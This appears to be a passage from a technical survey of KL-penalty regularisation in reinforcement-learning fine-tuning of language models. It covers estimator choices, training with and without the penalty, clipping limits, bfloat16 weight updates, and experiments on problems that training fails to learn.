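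With k3 in the reward, the problem is no longer well defined. It follows from the formulas of Shah and colleagues that, in a one-step problem, the program in effect maximises

J(π) − λ[KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π)].

The forward KL is now added to the score, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability of a response that the reference uses approaches zero. In the example, a policy that answers A one time in a million, and B and C equally often otherwise, scores about 8.1 at λ = 1, although no return exceeds 2. Making A rarer raises the score further, so there is no maximum.

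Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using mathematics problems and λ between 0.05 and 1. Training with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely at every λ, as expected for an objective with no upper bound. Some runs with k1 in the loss were unstable. The other two combinations were stable, but k1 in the reward, the correct one, gave better models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at λ = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%.

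DeepSeek corrects the gradient another way, by multiplying k3 by the importance ratio π/π_old before differentiating, which makes the gradient for each token unbiased. Without this correction, the gradient weights a token by u, which has no upper limit. A token with probability 0.1 under the reference and 0.0001 under the policy gets a weight of 1,000. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that k2 has the wrong average but the right gradient when the samples come from the current policy. It therefore describes an estimator that takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2.

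### Training without a KL term

Many developers avoid these difficulties by setting λ = 0. For example, *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason between calls to external tools, includes a KL term in its formula but sets its coefficient to 0.0.

Without the regulariser, an optimal policy still exists if there are finitely many responses, but it is rarely unique. Under a 0-or-1 reward, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, so the objective no longer preserves the reference policy's odds between correct responses. No softmax policy with finite logits attains the maximum unless every response is correct, so further training can always raise the expected reward slightly.

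There are good reasons to drop the penalty when a program can verify the answer. The policy then has no learned reward model to exploit, and a reward of 0 or 1 cannot be heavy-tailed. DeepSeek reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics, though it gives no figures. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with fresh samples, smaller values of λ gave better results for both stable combinations. In the SAGE comparison, however, removing the penalty raised the training reward but lowered test results by about one percentage point, a difference too small to settle the question.

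The case for keeping the KL penalty is stronger when the training data are out of date. Large training runs are often asynchronous, so the model learns from responses generated several updates earlier. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic puzzle with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Runs without a KL penalty became unstable, but adding the penalty in either of its two stable forms kept training stable, even at λ = 0.005. They also note earlier work where regularly resetting the reference policy closed the remaining performance gap between training with and without KL.

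Rewards that are only partly verifiable provide another reason. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, train models to operate apps and websites. Their data record one correct action for each screen, so the reward treats any other action as a failure, even if it would also work. They prove that the probability of completing a task of H steps is at least

1 − H × C × (1 − M − η).

Here M is how often the policy matches the recorded action, η is how often it takes a different valid action, and C is the largest factor by which it visits any screen more often than that screen appears in the data. With H = 10, C = 1 and M + η = 0.98, the bound is 80%. Only M can be measured from the data, and it predicts real success only if C and η are kept within limits, which a KL penalty does.

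The mathematics supports the direction of the claimed effect better than its size. If the KL from the reference is at most ε on each screen, the bound from Yang and colleagues allows C to rise by H√(2ε)/ρ, where ρ is the frequency of the rarest screen in the data. With H = 10, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.001, the bound allows a rise of 2,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. The same paper also reports experimental support for the penalty. Its 8-billion-parameter model improved on the base model by 12.2 percentage points on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, but this gain comes from the whole training method, including new data and a different form of imitation.

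### Limits on each update

Training without a KL term usually still restrains the policy. PPO and GRPO clip the importance ratio, so once a token's ratio has moved beyond 1 + ε or 1 − ε in the direction its reward favours, the objective gives no benefit for moving it further. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that for small steps this limits the KL of each update to the order of ε², even at λ = 0. If every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL is at most about 0.02 nats per token. The paper also reports that the KL remained bounded during a DAPO run.

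Clipping limits the policy's distance from the previous policy, not from the reference. A token's probability could rise by a factor of 1.2 each round and be about 9,000 times higher after 50 rounds. Clipping therefore slows the policy but does not determine where it ends up or make the optimum unique.

Clipping also does not guarantee that whole responses stay close to the old policy, because updates to other tokens can still move a clipped token's probability. DeepSeek adds a check that ignores a response with a below-average reward if the response's average log-ratio between the old and current policies exceeds a threshold. *CARM* (2026) tests whether the check should also cover responses with above-average rewards. Qwen3.5-9B scored 75.6% on AIME problems when the check covered all responses and 60.3% when it covered only those with below-average rewards. On a programming benchmark, it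 scored 50.6% and 42.2%, respectively. The experiment used CARM's own measure of mismatch, so it tests DeepSeek's choice of which responses to check rather than its exact rule.

### What a network can represent

A network can represent only some of the policies in Π, and the midpoint used in the proof of uniqueness may not be among them. A network may therefore have several best settings of its weights even if the penalty is strictly convex in the policy. At least one best setting must exist, because a computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, so the network has finitely many settings.

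Zhu and colleagues model each update as a projection of the ideal policy, π*, onto the set of policies that the network can represent. The new policy is the one in this set that minimises KL(π*‖π), whereas maximising the regularised objective minimises KL(π‖π*). Both minimisations give π* if the network can represent it, but otherwise they may give different policies.

Rounding narrows the choice further. Many programs store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a weight changes only if an update exceeds roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its size. Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of stored weights were unchanged after training with verifiable rewards, compared with 0.6% to 19% after imitation training. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights did change. Rounding is only part of the explanation, because the updates consistently fell in the same regions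 of the network across datasets and algorithms.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) shows how far training can fall short of the optimum. The study covers mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. It calls a problem unlearnable if the success rate was still below 10% at the end of training, even though correct responses had appeared along the way. The table gives the shares of problems that were consistently unlearnable across three training runs, along with those for which a run never produced a correct response.

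| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

At λ = 0.1, the derived optimum would raise a success rate of 1% to over 99%. To find out why training did not achieve this on the unlearnable problems, Chen and colleagues removed the KL term, loosened the clipping and, in a separate test, gave every problem the same number of correct responses in each batch. None of these changes made the problems learnable. Correct responses to them were also no less likely under the reference policy than correct responses to other problems, so the KL penalty did not discourage them more.

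The network's shared weights are a better explanation. Chen and colleagues calculated how training on correct responses to each problem would change the weights. The changes for unlearnable problems had little in common with those for other problems, so progress on the others did not carry over. Many of the correct answers also came from faulty reasoning, so training on them would teach the model little that generalises.

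When training stops also matters. Chen and colleagues judged success at the point where results on separate validation problems stopped improving. In longer runs, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply, but validation results fell. Moving closer to the optimum on these training problems made the model worse at new ones.
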